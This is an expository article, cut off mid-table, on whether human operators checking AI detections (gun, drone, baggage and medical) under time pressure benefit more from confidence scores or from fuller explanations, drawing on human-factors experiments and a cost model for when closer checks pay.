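# Confidence scores or fuller explanations: what to show operators who check AI detections under time pressure

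## Detections, confidence scores and explanations

An AI detection aid marks objects or events in images, video or sensor data, and a human operator accepts or rejects each mark. In an example from Omnilert, a company that sells gun detection software for security cameras, the software draws boxes around two people and an object in a school hallway. It labels the object "handgun" and gives it a confidence score of 0.94. The score is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the mark is to be right. A trained person then confirms or dismisses the alert. The time from alert to decision "can be just seconds", according to Omnilert's *Human Foundation of AI Gun Detection Systems*.

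Designers disagree about what the operator should see. Some show only the box, label and score, because the operator has no time to read more. Others add an explanation of the detection, such as a heat map over the image or a written reason. The choice matters most when the detector is wrong, since the operator's job is to catch its errors.

### From pixels to a score

The detector resizes each frame to a standard size and passes it through a neural network, which responds to edges and simple shapes in its early layers and to larger forms, such as the outline of a gun, in its later ones. The network then proposes boxes. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, write each proposal as

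d = [(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂), O, (p₁, …, p_C)]

The four coordinates fix the corners of the box. O, the objectness, is the probability that the box contains an object of any class. The values p₁ to p_C are the probabilities that it contains each of the C classes the detector can recognise, such as handgun, knife and phone. Many detectors multiply the objectness by the highest class probability to get the single number on the screen. For example, an objectness of 0.96 and a class probability of 0.98 give a score of 0.94.

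A network proposes far more boxes than there are objects, so two filters remove the excess. A confidence threshold drops every box that scores below a chosen value, and non-maximum suppression keeps only the highest-scoring box where several overlap on the same object. Each remaining box is a detection, with one label and one score. The threshold largely determines how many detections the operator has to check. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer guns but mistakenly flags more phones and umbrellas. The operator is not shown objects that score below the threshold, so displaying scores or explanations can't help with them.

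*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) defines a confidence score as the chance that the prediction is correct. By that definition, about 94 of every 100 detections scored 0.94 should be correct. A developer has to check both calibration, which is whether the scores match actual accuracy in this way, and discrimination, which is whether wrong detections get lower scores than correct ones.

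In video, the confidence score on screen may come from an earlier frame. *Drone Detection and Tracking with YOLO and a Rule-based Method* (2025) describes a camera system that follows small drones. Its detector loses the target in some frames because the score suddenly drops or something blocks the view. To keep the track steady, a rule looks for a new box that overlaps the last valid one closely enough, accepts it, and replaces its low score with the earlier high one. If the display shows the replacement, the operator sees a high score for a frame that the detector scored low.

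### Where the operator sits

Operators have evidence besides the confidence score. Omnilert's *Professional Monitoring* describes a verifier who switches between the full frame, a close-up of the suspected gun and a short video clip, then confirms with a tap or a click. The verifier also considers questions the detector cannot settle. Omnilert's *The Promise and Limits of AI in Security* gives the examples of whether the person is in uniform and whether the scene is a rehearsal with props. A score of 0.94 doesn't help with either question, because it applies only to the label on the box, and the detector may well label a convincing stage pistol a gun.

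Other jobs have the same chain at a different pace. In sonar mine hunting, operators search images of the seabed for mine-like shapes. The shapes stay where they are, so operators can often return to them. The University of Waterloo's *Exploring Human-Artificial Intelligence Integration in Safety-Critical Domains* describes a study of how to show AI confidence to navy mine hunters and radiologists, including how well the training data represent the image in front of them. Airport baggage screeners check one X-ray image after another while a queue builds up, though they can stop the belt or send a bag for a hand search. In counter-drone work, the object moves, and operators have less time to decide as a drone approaches.

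Drone search for missing people falls somewhere between. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes a pilot who watches one screen on which a person seen from 100 metres or more covers a few pixels. With several drones, the operator must divide attention among alerts. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated search in which one operator supervises a fleet and must approve every suspected target. The operator sets two thresholds. If a detection exceeds the higher one, the drone stops, sends an alert with the score and waits. If it exceeds only the lower one, the drone keeps scanning around the object and sends an expiring alert, which the operator can check if there is time. If the score never reaches the higher threshold, the drone dismisses the detection by itself.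 The score therefore both informs the operator and determines which detections can be dismissed without the operator seeing them.

Pace can also differ within one trade. Aharari, writing on defect detection in factories, contrasts inspecting separate trays with monitoring a moving conveyor, and argues that designers should fit explanations to the pace of the task and the risk of an error.

### What the screen can show

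The simplest display shows only the box and label. A score adds one number or grade. A fuller explanation is anything beyond the score that gives grounds for an output. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed experiments on decision aids and found explanations in the form of feature importance, if-then rules, similar examples, counterfactuals and written rationales.

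A heat map colours the pixels that most influenced the detector's output. Andres and colleagues describe a way to make one without access to the inside of the detector. The software covers random parts of the image, runs the detector again on each altered copy, and compares the new outputs with the original detection. Pixels get a high value if covering them tends to weaken the detection. If the "handgun" detection vanishes whenever a mask hides the barrel, the heat map highlights the barrel. Each extra run adds computing time. Unlike a whole-image classifier, a detector decides where the box goes as well as what class it gets. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, can explain each decision separately, so an operator who sees one heat map needs to know which decision it explains.

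A factor list names the factors that affected the aid's output and sometimes gives their weights. It suits aids that combine several measurements better than those that work from raw pixels. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) used such a display for an aid that recommends one of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. Bars show the aid's estimates of each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and symbols show the weather and other conditions it took into account. A missing symbol can show the operator that the aid overlooked a condition.

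Similar examples are past cases with known outcomes that resemble the present one, such as four earlier images that triggered a handgun alert, three showing real guns and one showing a drill. A counterfactual describes a change that would have flipped the output. Written reasons state the grounds for the output in a sentence written by a model or a human expert. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-specialists, warns that feature maps can create an illusion of causality and reinforce confirmation bias, and that similar examples leave users to find the relevant features themselves.

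All these are local explanations when they concern one output. A global explanation describes the system in general, including its accuracy on test data, the features that matter most overall and the data behind it. The University of York's *Interpretability requirements* assigns local explanations to end-users, who want to understand individual decisions, and mostly global ones to developers. That seems right for the moment of the alert, but operators can use global knowledge too. For example, they can learn in training that a detector often mistakes umbrellas for rifles, which takes up no room on the screen. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes a tool that works at both levels. It uses a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, trained on a record of where the original model was right and wrong. The tree describes the kinds of case in which the model tends to fail, and it can also flag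 a new case as a likely failure.

An explanation can be wrong. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the accuracy of a decision from the accuracy of its explanation. When a detection is false, an accurate heat map may help the operator see the error, for example by highlighting an umbrella handle that the detector mistook for its target. But a fluent written explanation may misdescribe how the detector reached a correct answer, and an operator in a hurry would be unlikely to notice.

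### Whether a score is an explanation

Researchers disagree about whether a bare confidence score counts as a form of explanation. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, treat it as one. They gave clinicians a diagnosis from breast ultrasound, then added in turn a probability for each possible diagnosis, the location of the suspected tumour, and areas of high and low confidence, and they treated these displays as different levels of explainability. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), the condition "without explanations" already includes the prediction, the confidence and the system's test accuracy. A finding that explanations did not help could therefore mean in the first design that the score was useless, and in the second that nothing improved on the score.

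Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists model confidence among local explanations but concedes that it is "not a direct explanation for how and why the prediction is made". Ma's survey includes anything that helps users understand the AI, and a confidence score helps them decide whether to rely on it. Users may share this broad view of explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports Lim and Dey's finding that certainty is one of the kinds of information people want when an application explains itself.

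The narrower view separates confidence scores from explanations, based on what an explanation should provide. Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to an output or process. They cover confidence under a separate principle, that a system should answer only within its limits. Tatasciore and colleagues also separate the two. They use a model in which *transparency* covers an aid's goals, then the reasoning behind its advice, then the projected outcomes. They acknowledge that confidence overlaps with projected outcomes, but they class it as statistical uncertainty that gives no insight into the aid's inner workings. *Beyond Predictions* states more bluntly that a score is a mathematical output and does not imply that the model "knows why" it might be wrong.

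Suppose two gun detections both score 0.94, one because of a barrel and a grip, the other because of a dark phone at the end of an outstretched arm. An operator who sees only the scores can't tell these detections apart. A confidence score therefore doesn't explain a detection, though a low score can still prompt a useful second look.

A confidence score can itself need explaining, which is another reason to treat it as separate from an explanation. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* shows users how changes in the input would alter the confidence. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) starts from explanations that list a set of conditions sufficient for a prediction. Inputs that meet the same conditions can still receive different scores, so the paper computes the lowest confidence among them, which it calls the minimum confidence threshold. Separating scores from explanations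 is also practical, because a designer can show either one without the other and test what each contributes.

### Accepting too much, rejecting too much

Over-reliance, which human-factors researchers also call misuse, means accepting wrong outputs. Under-reliance, or disuse, means rejecting correct ones. In the school hallway, an over-reliant operator might lock down the school over an umbrella, while an under-reliant one might dismiss a real gun. A display that reduces one kind of error can easily increase the other, so a test has to count both. In an invented example, an operator judges 200 detections, of which 150 are correct and 50 are wrong.

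| | Detection correct | Detection wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operator accepts | 135 | 20 |
| Operator rejects | 15 | 30 |

The hit rate is the share of correct detections that the operator accepts, here 135 / 150 = 0.90. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong detections that the operator rejects, here 30 / 50 = 0.60. The second rate directly measures how well the operator catches errors, which overall accuracy can hide. An operator who accepted all 200 detections without looking would make the right decision 75% of the time and catch no errors.

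Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the operator's ability to tell right from wrong from any general tendency to agree. It needs the false acceptance rate, which is 1 minus the correct rejection rate, here 0.40. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.40) about −0.25. Then

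d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate) = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)] = −½ (1.28 − 0.25) ≈ −0.51

Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for an operator who accepts right and wrong detections equally often, and it rises as the operator separates them better. Response bias, c, is negative for an operator who leans towards agreeing. Suppose a more sceptical colleague accepts 117 of the 150 correct detections and rejects 39 of the 50 wrong ones. Both rates are 0.78, which gives a d′ of 1.54 and a c of 0. The colleague catches nine more errors than the first operator but also rejects 18 more correct detections, and is practically no better at telling them apart. A display that made the first operator respond like the second would change how readily people agree without improving their sensitivity. That may still be useful where a false acceptance does far more harm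 than a false rejection.

The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Tatasciore and colleagues use a common correction, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases. When the numbers of right and wrong detections are unequal, this correction gives the operator who accepts all 200 marks a d′ of about 0.4, even though that operator hasn't distinguished right detections from wrong ones. The raw counts should therefore be reported with d′.

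Before filling in such a table, a tester has to decide what makes a detection correct, such as whether a stage pistol counts as a handgun, and what counts as one case. An umbrella that stays in view for thirty frames can produce thirty false detections but only one alert. Venkat and Anjali count false detections per frame and treat the number of distinct alerts as a separate quantity. The operator's work depends on the alerts. Guns that the detector never marked are not in the table, so a tester has to count them separately.

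## How much an operator can read in the time available

The number of alerts also limits how long an operator can spend on each one. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) says that an operator may have only a few tens of seconds to detect, classify, escalate and respond to a dangerous drone. For passport control, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. Reading anything on the display takes some of that time, which is the main reason to show only a score.

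### Why some designers show only a score

An operator can read "0.94" or "high" in a moment. A heat map takes longer because the operator has to compare it with the image underneath, and a written reason of more than a few words also takes longer. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013) uses decision theory to argue that adding even correct and relevant information to a display can make decisions worse in an emergency, because reading takes time and people who try to take in a lot of data quickly can get confused. If extra information took no time or effort to use, it could only improve a decision, since people could ignore whatever didn't help.

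Explanations also take mental effort. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four displays for people triaging cybersecurity alerts. One showed only the confidence score, and the others gave written explanations, counterfactuals, or a hybrid of explanation types. Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. Their ratings were highest for counterfactuals, and higher for the hybrid than for the score alone. Counterfactuals improved accuracy but slowed triage, because they gave participants a lot of information and sliders to inspect. In the breast ultrasound study, Rezaeian and colleagues likewise found that the most detailed display raised mental demand, while concise, visually clear explanations had the most potential to reduce it.

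In the same cybersecurity experiment, participants triaged alerts fastest with the written explanations, not with the bare score, which is evidence against the designers' view. A short reason may save people from having to work out what an alert is about. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) also found that people decided faster with a more transparent display and spent less effort verifying the automation's advice. That saving is welcome only if they still notice when the advice is wrong. To measure how much an explanation slows operators, designers should time the whole decision, because reading the explanation may save time elsewhere.

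Computing the explanation also takes time. *Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery* (Ben Hassine, 2025), a student project report hosted by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), compares ways of making heat maps for a detector of vehicles in aerial photographs. Methods that cover parts of the image and rerun the detector needed 1,000 to 5,000 runs per explanation. If each run takes 10 milliseconds, an assumed figure, the heat map takes 10 to 50 seconds, and a counter-drone operator may have to act before it arrives.

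Faster methods use the detector's internal activations and gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the network affected the output. They take under 200 milliseconds, but Ben Hassine found that they highlighted the wrong places. In the detector he tested, each box comes from a single cell of a coarse grid. Stretching that cell's heat map to the size of the image gives a small blob near the middle of the box, whatever the detector responded to. An operator could easily mistake this blob for evidence that the detector had responded to the right object.

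Computing time is a weaker objection than these figures suggest. D-RISE, one of the slow methods, can explain every box in an image with the same set of runs, so twelve detections need no more runs than one. Ben Hassine also proposes a method that traces which pixels affected the responsible cell. It needs one forward run and a fixed number of backward calculations, and he reports that it's about ten times faster than the masking methods. To test accuracy, he added and removed pixels in order of their supposed importance and tracked the detector's confidence. In one comparison the new method scored 0.868, D-RISE 0.865 and an ordinary gradient method −0.17. In the assumed case above, a tenfold speedup would still leave a wait of 1 to 5 seconds. That delay matters for live video, but much less for stored sonar images, where the system can compute the heat maps before an operator opens the file.

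### When a closer check pays

An operator who can't examine every detection closely has to accept some after only a glance. A simple rule shows which ones deserve more time. Suppose the operator accepts a detection unless a closer check gives a reason to reject it. The confidence score s is calibrated, so the detection is wrong with probability 1 − s. If it is wrong, the operator finds the error during the check with probability q and avoids the loss L from a false acceptance. If it is right, the operator wrongly rejects it after the check with probability r, which causes a loss M. The check takes t seconds, and each second adds a loss of k.

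Accepting without a check has an expected loss of (1 − s)L. Checking first has an expected loss of (1 − s)(1 − q)L + srM + kt. The check pays when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

(1 − s) × q × L > kt + s × r × M

The left side is the chance of an error, times the chance that checking will reveal it, times the loss avoided. The right side contains the loss from the time spent checking and the expected loss from rejecting a correct detection.

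The values in this example are invented. A check finds 70% of errors, and a false acceptance is a loss of 100 units. Checking also leads the operator to reject 5% of correct detections, and each mistake is a loss of 200 units because a real gun goes unreported. The time for one check counts as a loss of 10 units. For a detection scored 0.60, the left side is 0.40 × 0.70 × 100 = 28 and the right side is 10 + 0.60 × 0.05 × 200 = 16, so the check is worthwhile. At 0.90, the left side falls to 7 and the right side rises to 19, so it isn't. The two sides are equal at 0.75.

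People who advise operators to "take a closer look" tend to forget the last term. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that when people deliberated longer, they were more likely to keep their own judgement when the AI's advice was wrong, but also more likely to reject correct advice. This is a correlation, and people may have spent longer on cases that confused them, but it is still a reason not to assume that r is zero.

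Under this rule, a score and an explanation also do different jobs. The operator uses the score, s, to decide where to look. An explanation may raise q by making errors easier to see. It may also lower r or shorten the check. If the scores are badly calibrated, the operator looks in the wrong place. With the values above, if only 60% of detections scored 0.90 are correct, an operator who trusts the scores would skip checks worth making.

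Operators may also weigh the costs differently from their employer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the case alone. A correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one brings a penalty β, and solving the case costs effort λ. If P_AI is the AI's chance of being right and P_H the person's, the person does best to accept whenever

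P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

If the effort term, λ / (γ + β), is 0.10 and a person would be right 85% of the time, they gain by accepting any answer with a confidence of 0.75 or more, including many they would have improved on. Holstein and colleagues conclude that over-reliance can be rational even for someone with perfect information, and that better explanations won't remove it. Their conclusion seems too strong, since an explanation that makes the case easier to solve reduces λ. But it's a fair warning about operators whose employer measures them by how many alerts they clear.

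### A ten-minute example

The total time explanations take depends heavily on how many detections carry one. In a hypothetical shift, 120 detections arrive in 600 seconds. The operator needs to glance at each for 2 seconds to take in the image, label and score. The glances take 240 seconds and leave 360, enough for 20 checks of 18 seconds each. If the designer adds a heat map to every detection, and each glance takes 1.5 seconds longer, the glances take another 180 seconds and leave time for only 10 checks.

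Suppose the ten lowest-scored detections include six errors and the next ten include four. With the score alone, the operator checks all 20 and, catching 70% of the errors, finds seven on average. With a heat map on every detection, the operator has time to check only the lowest ten and can find at most six errors, even if the map exposes them all. To close that gap, the map would have to reveal errors during the glances at the other 110 detections, or cut each check to 9 seconds so that 20 fit again.

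The result changes if the heat map appears only when the operator opens a check. Each check then takes 1.5 seconds longer, or 19.5 seconds in total, so 18 checks fit into the 360 seconds. If errors are spread evenly through the second group of ten, those 18 detections contain about 9.2 errors. A map that raised the success rate from 70% to 90% would let the operator find about 8.3 of them. Even at 77%, the operator would find slightly more errors than without a map. The added time is therefore a much weaker reason against explaining only the doubtful detections than against explaining every detection.

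On a busy shift, how long an operator should spend on one detection depends on what they could find in that time by checking another, or by watching for objects that the detector missed. If all checks take about the same time and all errors do similar harm, the operator should start with the lowest score and work upwards until time runs out. If the harm differs, a detection in a crowded hall may deserve a check before a lower-scored one in an empty car park.

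The example also works only if detections can wait. If twelve arrive within 20 seconds and disappear as quickly, the operator needs 24 seconds just to glance at them. An average over ten minutes doesn't show such bursts, so a designer should also calculate the time available in the busiest half-minute.

### Explanations under time pressure

The arithmetic does not account for any loss of accuracy when operators hurry. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, tested whether a more informative display reduces the effects of time pressure. Participants in an uninhabited-vehicle task had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice from an automated aid, with a display of low or high transparency. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. In particular, they detected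 fewer of the aid's errors, according to a summary by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*.

High transparency improved accuracy, trust and usability, but it didn't cancel the effect of the shorter time. This counts against the claim that busy operators can't use extra information, although some of the work in question allows less than twelve seconds. The experiment varied transparency, and its abstract mentions no confidence score. Tatasciore and colleagues did test confidence information in a similar task and found that it didn't improve accuracy.

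Time pressure can change which form of help works best. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) asked people to solve puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to the aliens' symptoms. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation before deciding, while others saw them only after making their own initial decision. A third group got a random mix of these two arrangements and puzzles without help, and a control group had no help. Participants worked against two countdown timers, one for the session and one for each puzzle.

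In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. The results were mixed, and people largely kept the behaviour they had adopted when the timers first appeared, even after the timers had gone. The second experiment avoided this carry-over by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either timed or untimed. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster than those in the other conditions and over-relied on it more. The researchers didn't find that pattern without time pressure. An explanation was on the screen in both the timed and untimed sessions, so having one didn't stop hurried people from following wrong advice. The study didn't report showing confidence scores.

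It also found that people who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half. Among people who saw the mix of displays, those who over-relied less were more accurate than either unaided people or the AI alone, while the heavy over-reliers were not. The paper suggests withholding advice until an over-relier has made a first decision, which would slow that person down but could raise accuracy. Making a full first decision on each of 120 detections would use up an operator's ten minutes, so a designer could impose the delay only on low-scored detections.

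A much faster task gives some support for letting people look first. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people watched a simulated drone flight in virtual reality and classified objects on the ground as targets or non-targets. They had 2.5 seconds to respond. A marker around each object showed the AI's classification, red for a target and blue for a non-target. In some blocks the AI was fast but less accurate, and in others it was slow but more accurate. When the AI was right, people classified 87.1% of objects correctly with the fast version and 90.3% with the slow one. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2% with the fast version and 61.1% with the slow one.

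Baker and colleagues argue that the fast cue made people comply instantly, whereas the delay gave them time to form their own view. The experiment can't confirm this, because the slower AI was also more accurate. But people would normally trust a more accurate aid more and find its errors harder to catch, so the delay more likely explains the better result. They also simulated teams by combining individual responses. When the advice was misleading, teams of eight reached about 74% with the fast AI and 100% with the slow one, because people misled by the fast cue tended to make the same mistakes. A second reviewer who sees the same instant cue may therefore add less protection than expected. The marker showed only a colour, so the experiment didn't test whether a low confidence score would have made people hesitate.

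### Whether hurried people follow the aid more

In medicine, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how far experts moved towards an AI's estimate. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a break of two weeks, with the AI's estimate. They rated half the images in each round against a timer. If I is the expert's initial estimate, A the AI's and F the final one, reliance is

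|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Reliance is 0 if the expert ignored the AI and 1 if the expert adopted its estimate. An expert who first said 40%, saw an AI estimate of 60% and settled on 50% would score 0.5. Reliance was higher with the timer than without it, a statistically significant difference. In a separate model of the same answers, experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, but still slightly less than their own first estimate.

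AI support improved performance overall and softened the effect of time pressure. But in about 7% of cases, experts gave up a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024), a companion analysis of the same experts, examines cases where the AI repeated an expert's own mistake. This agreement encouraged experts to stick with the error, though less so under time pressure. Both papers analyse the experts' confidence in their own estimates, but neither tests a confidence score from the AI.

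Following the aid more closely can be sensible if the aid is more accurate than the person. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the decision of a simulated recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. At all three viewing times, the system's advice improved accuracy overall but made answers worse when the system was wrong. The overall improvement was largest when people had the least time.

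The experiment provides limited evidence about how well people catch errors, for two reasons. The system made only two errors at each speed, and the faces disappeared before its decision appeared, so participants had to correct it from memory. A passport officer can look at the traveller again and may well catch more errors. Participants saw the system's decision without a score for the individual pair, although the underlying algorithm produced a similarity value that a designer could have shown.

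Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to search each X-ray image of a bag for a gun or knife. Participants uncovered the image piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it they searched. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time marked the whole bag red or green. Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5, and sensitivity, the ability to tell bags with a weapon from bags without one, fell from 2.81 to 1.96. Participants with 5 seconds searched less of the bags without a weapon before giving up, but the researchers found no sign that they depended more on the aid.

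The quality of the aid probably explains the difference. Participants were slightly more accurate without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so they had little reason to rely on it. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises the opposite case from earlier work by Rice and Keller (2009), in which the aid was highly reliable. People with plenty of time tended to ignore that aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure they followed it, and matched or beat its accuracy. A team can therefore become more accurate overall by checking less, but the aid's remaining errors then go uncorrected.

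Salatino and colleagues tested people closer to the real job, 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with or without AI advice. On a scale from −100 to 100, their sense of responsibility averaged 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4. It was also lower with AI advice (69.1) than without (75.2). These differences are small. Salatino and colleagues don't report results separately for right and wrong advice, so it is unclear whether participants caught fewer errors when hurried.

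Only Holstein and colleagues showed confidence scores to people working under a time limit. Their 180 participants had five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs, an average of ten seconds each. Everyone saw the AI's confidence as one of four grades from very low to very high, but pay differed between groups. One group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus for solving an image correctly without accepting the AI's answer. A third also earned 3 pence, but its bonus was 6 pence and applied only when the AI's confidence was low.

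The bonus tied to low confidence reduced over-reliance and improved performance. The flat bonus led some people to sacrifice accuracy for the extra pay. Since the first group had the same confidence grades, seeing the grades wasn't enough to make people focus their effort where the AI was weak. However, all groups had the same time limit and grades, so the experiment can't measure the effect of either.

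| Experiment | Time allowed | What the aid showed | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and Loft | 12 or 25 s | Advice with low or high transparency | None reported |
| Swaroop and colleagues | With or without timers | Recommendation and explanation | None reported |
| Baker and colleagues | 2.5 s | Red or blue marker | None |
| Rosbach and colleagues | With or without a timer | Estimated percentage | None reported |
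| Hua and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 s | Same or different person | None per case |
| Rieger and colleagues | 5 or 10 s | Red or green cue | None |
| Salatino and colleagues | 4 or 15 s | Recommendation | None reported |
| Holstein and colleagues | 5 min for everyone | Predicted class | Four grades for everyone |

None of these experiments compared showing a score with showing no score at different speeds, so they don't test the designers' plausible claim that a score is the only thing a hurried operator can use.

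### What counter-drone designers recommend

Doroftei and colleagues offer a compromise between a bare score and a full explanation. They draw on trials of counter-drone systems from several vendors and recommend a display in three layers. The map, tracks and alerts stay visible all the time. Camera views, radar panels and track histories open when the operator needs them. Logs and settings are one level deeper.

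Confidence belongs in the top layer. The guidance is to combine it with severity, so that an uncertain sign of a minor problem stays unobtrusive while a confident detection of a serious threat stands out. Operators found simple confidence badges easier to interpret than numbers hidden in a submenu. This supports showing confidence in the main view, but it doesn't show that badges are easier to interpret than visible numbers. The main view should also show how old the data are, for example with a halo that fades, because a high score from several seconds ago may no longer apply.

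Much of the advice aims to make checks shorter. Selecting a track should turn the camera towards it in one action. A high-priority alert should come with the map position, the latest camera frame, any radio identification and a short timeline. When the system changes its classification, it should briefly name the sensors or features behind the change. Doroftei and colleagues report that operators who saw such reasons judged the system's reliability better and second-guessed it less. Operators also need fewer glances if the display groups related alerts, limits repeats from the same track and clusters low-priority objects when the scene gets busy.

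These are sensible ways to reduce t in the checking rule and leave time for more checks. The evidence for them is weaker than an experiment would provide, because the guidance pools observations from trials and gives no error rates for competing displays. Its proposed performance measures include the time to acknowledge an alert, to get a camera on the target and to reach a verified decision, but an operator could do well on all three by quickly accepting every wrong detection.

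Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people who could choose how much information to see used automation no more accurately than people with a fixed setting. When operators have to open details themselves, those who believe a wrong detection have little reason to do so, especially if its score is high. The counter-drone guidance partly avoids this problem by attaching the evidence bundle to every high-priority alert. A designer could do the same for severe alerts with low scores, where a second look is most valuable under the checking rule.

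## Whether confidence scores help operators catch errors

Under the checking rule, a low score is a reason to look again. Experiments have had mixed results on whether seeing scores helps operators catch more errors. A confidence display clearly helped pilots in a flight simulator, but similar information made no overall difference to students who used an aid to choose vehicles for missions.

### Pilots and an icing aid

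McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and respond to in-flight icing, which can make an aircraft stall. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, adds that the overall reliability was 70% and that the display covered the current trial and the four before it.

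Pilots with the display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to change their response when the first one didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. Price reports that pilots without the display made about twice as many errors and followed wrong advice more often, especially when their workload was high.

This is strong evidence for scores because the participants were experts doing urgent work and the study measured stalls, which matter more than ratings of trust. McGuirl and Sarter suggest that the findings can inform aids for other high-tempo work, which would include counter-drone control. But an unusual property of their aid limits how far the result generalises.

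Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the aid was right on 89% of trials when its confidence was high and on only 25% when it was low. Pilots commonly reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. A pilot who does this with 100 such recommendations avoids 75 errors and rejects 25 correct recommendations. That's a good policy if accepting a wrong recommendation does as much harm as rejecting a correct one. The pilots could therefore benefit from the display without checking the advice at all.

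Operators rarely see very low scores, because the confidence threshold removes those detections. They are more likely to see a gun detection scored 0.60. If the scores are calibrated, an operator who rejected every detection with that score would dismiss three real guns for every two false alarms avoided.

The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session. Every pilot missed it, with or without the confidence display. Price reports that McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display didn't demand extra attention. Price objects that when everyone fails, the result can't show whether one group had less attention to spare. So the experiment doesn't establish that a confidence display requires no extra attention.

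### Students and a vehicle-selection aid

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence information that never fell below 50%. Each of 131 undergraduates completed 200 missions with the vehicle-selection aid described earlier. They had up to 25 seconds per mission to accept the recommended vehicle or choose the other one.

The aid was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a relevant condition, such as rain along the route, or miscalculated its effect. A tenth of the correct recommendations contained the same kinds of mistake, but these were too small to change the answer. Participants who rejected every recommendation with a visible flaw would therefore have rejected some correct ones.

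Sixty-seven participants saw each recommendation labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and the other 64 saw no label. Those who saw labels learned in training that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being correct. The labels were perfectly calibrated. In each block of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones. After every mission, participants found out whether the aid and their own choice had been correct, so those who saw labels could also learn from experience how reliable each label was.

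Each participant did one block with low transparency and one with high transparency. The low-transparency display showed how the aid weighed travel time, fuel and discovery. The high-transparency display also showed the aid's calculations, using the bars and symbols described earlier.

| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c | Time for correct decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
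| No confidence label, low transparency | 0.85 | 0.72 | 1.79 | −0.23 | 11.9 s |
| No confidence label, high transparency | 0.91 | 0.73 | 2.18 | −0.40 | 10.7 s |
| Confidence label, low transparency | 0.87 | 0.72 | 1.83 | −0.27 | 11.4 s |
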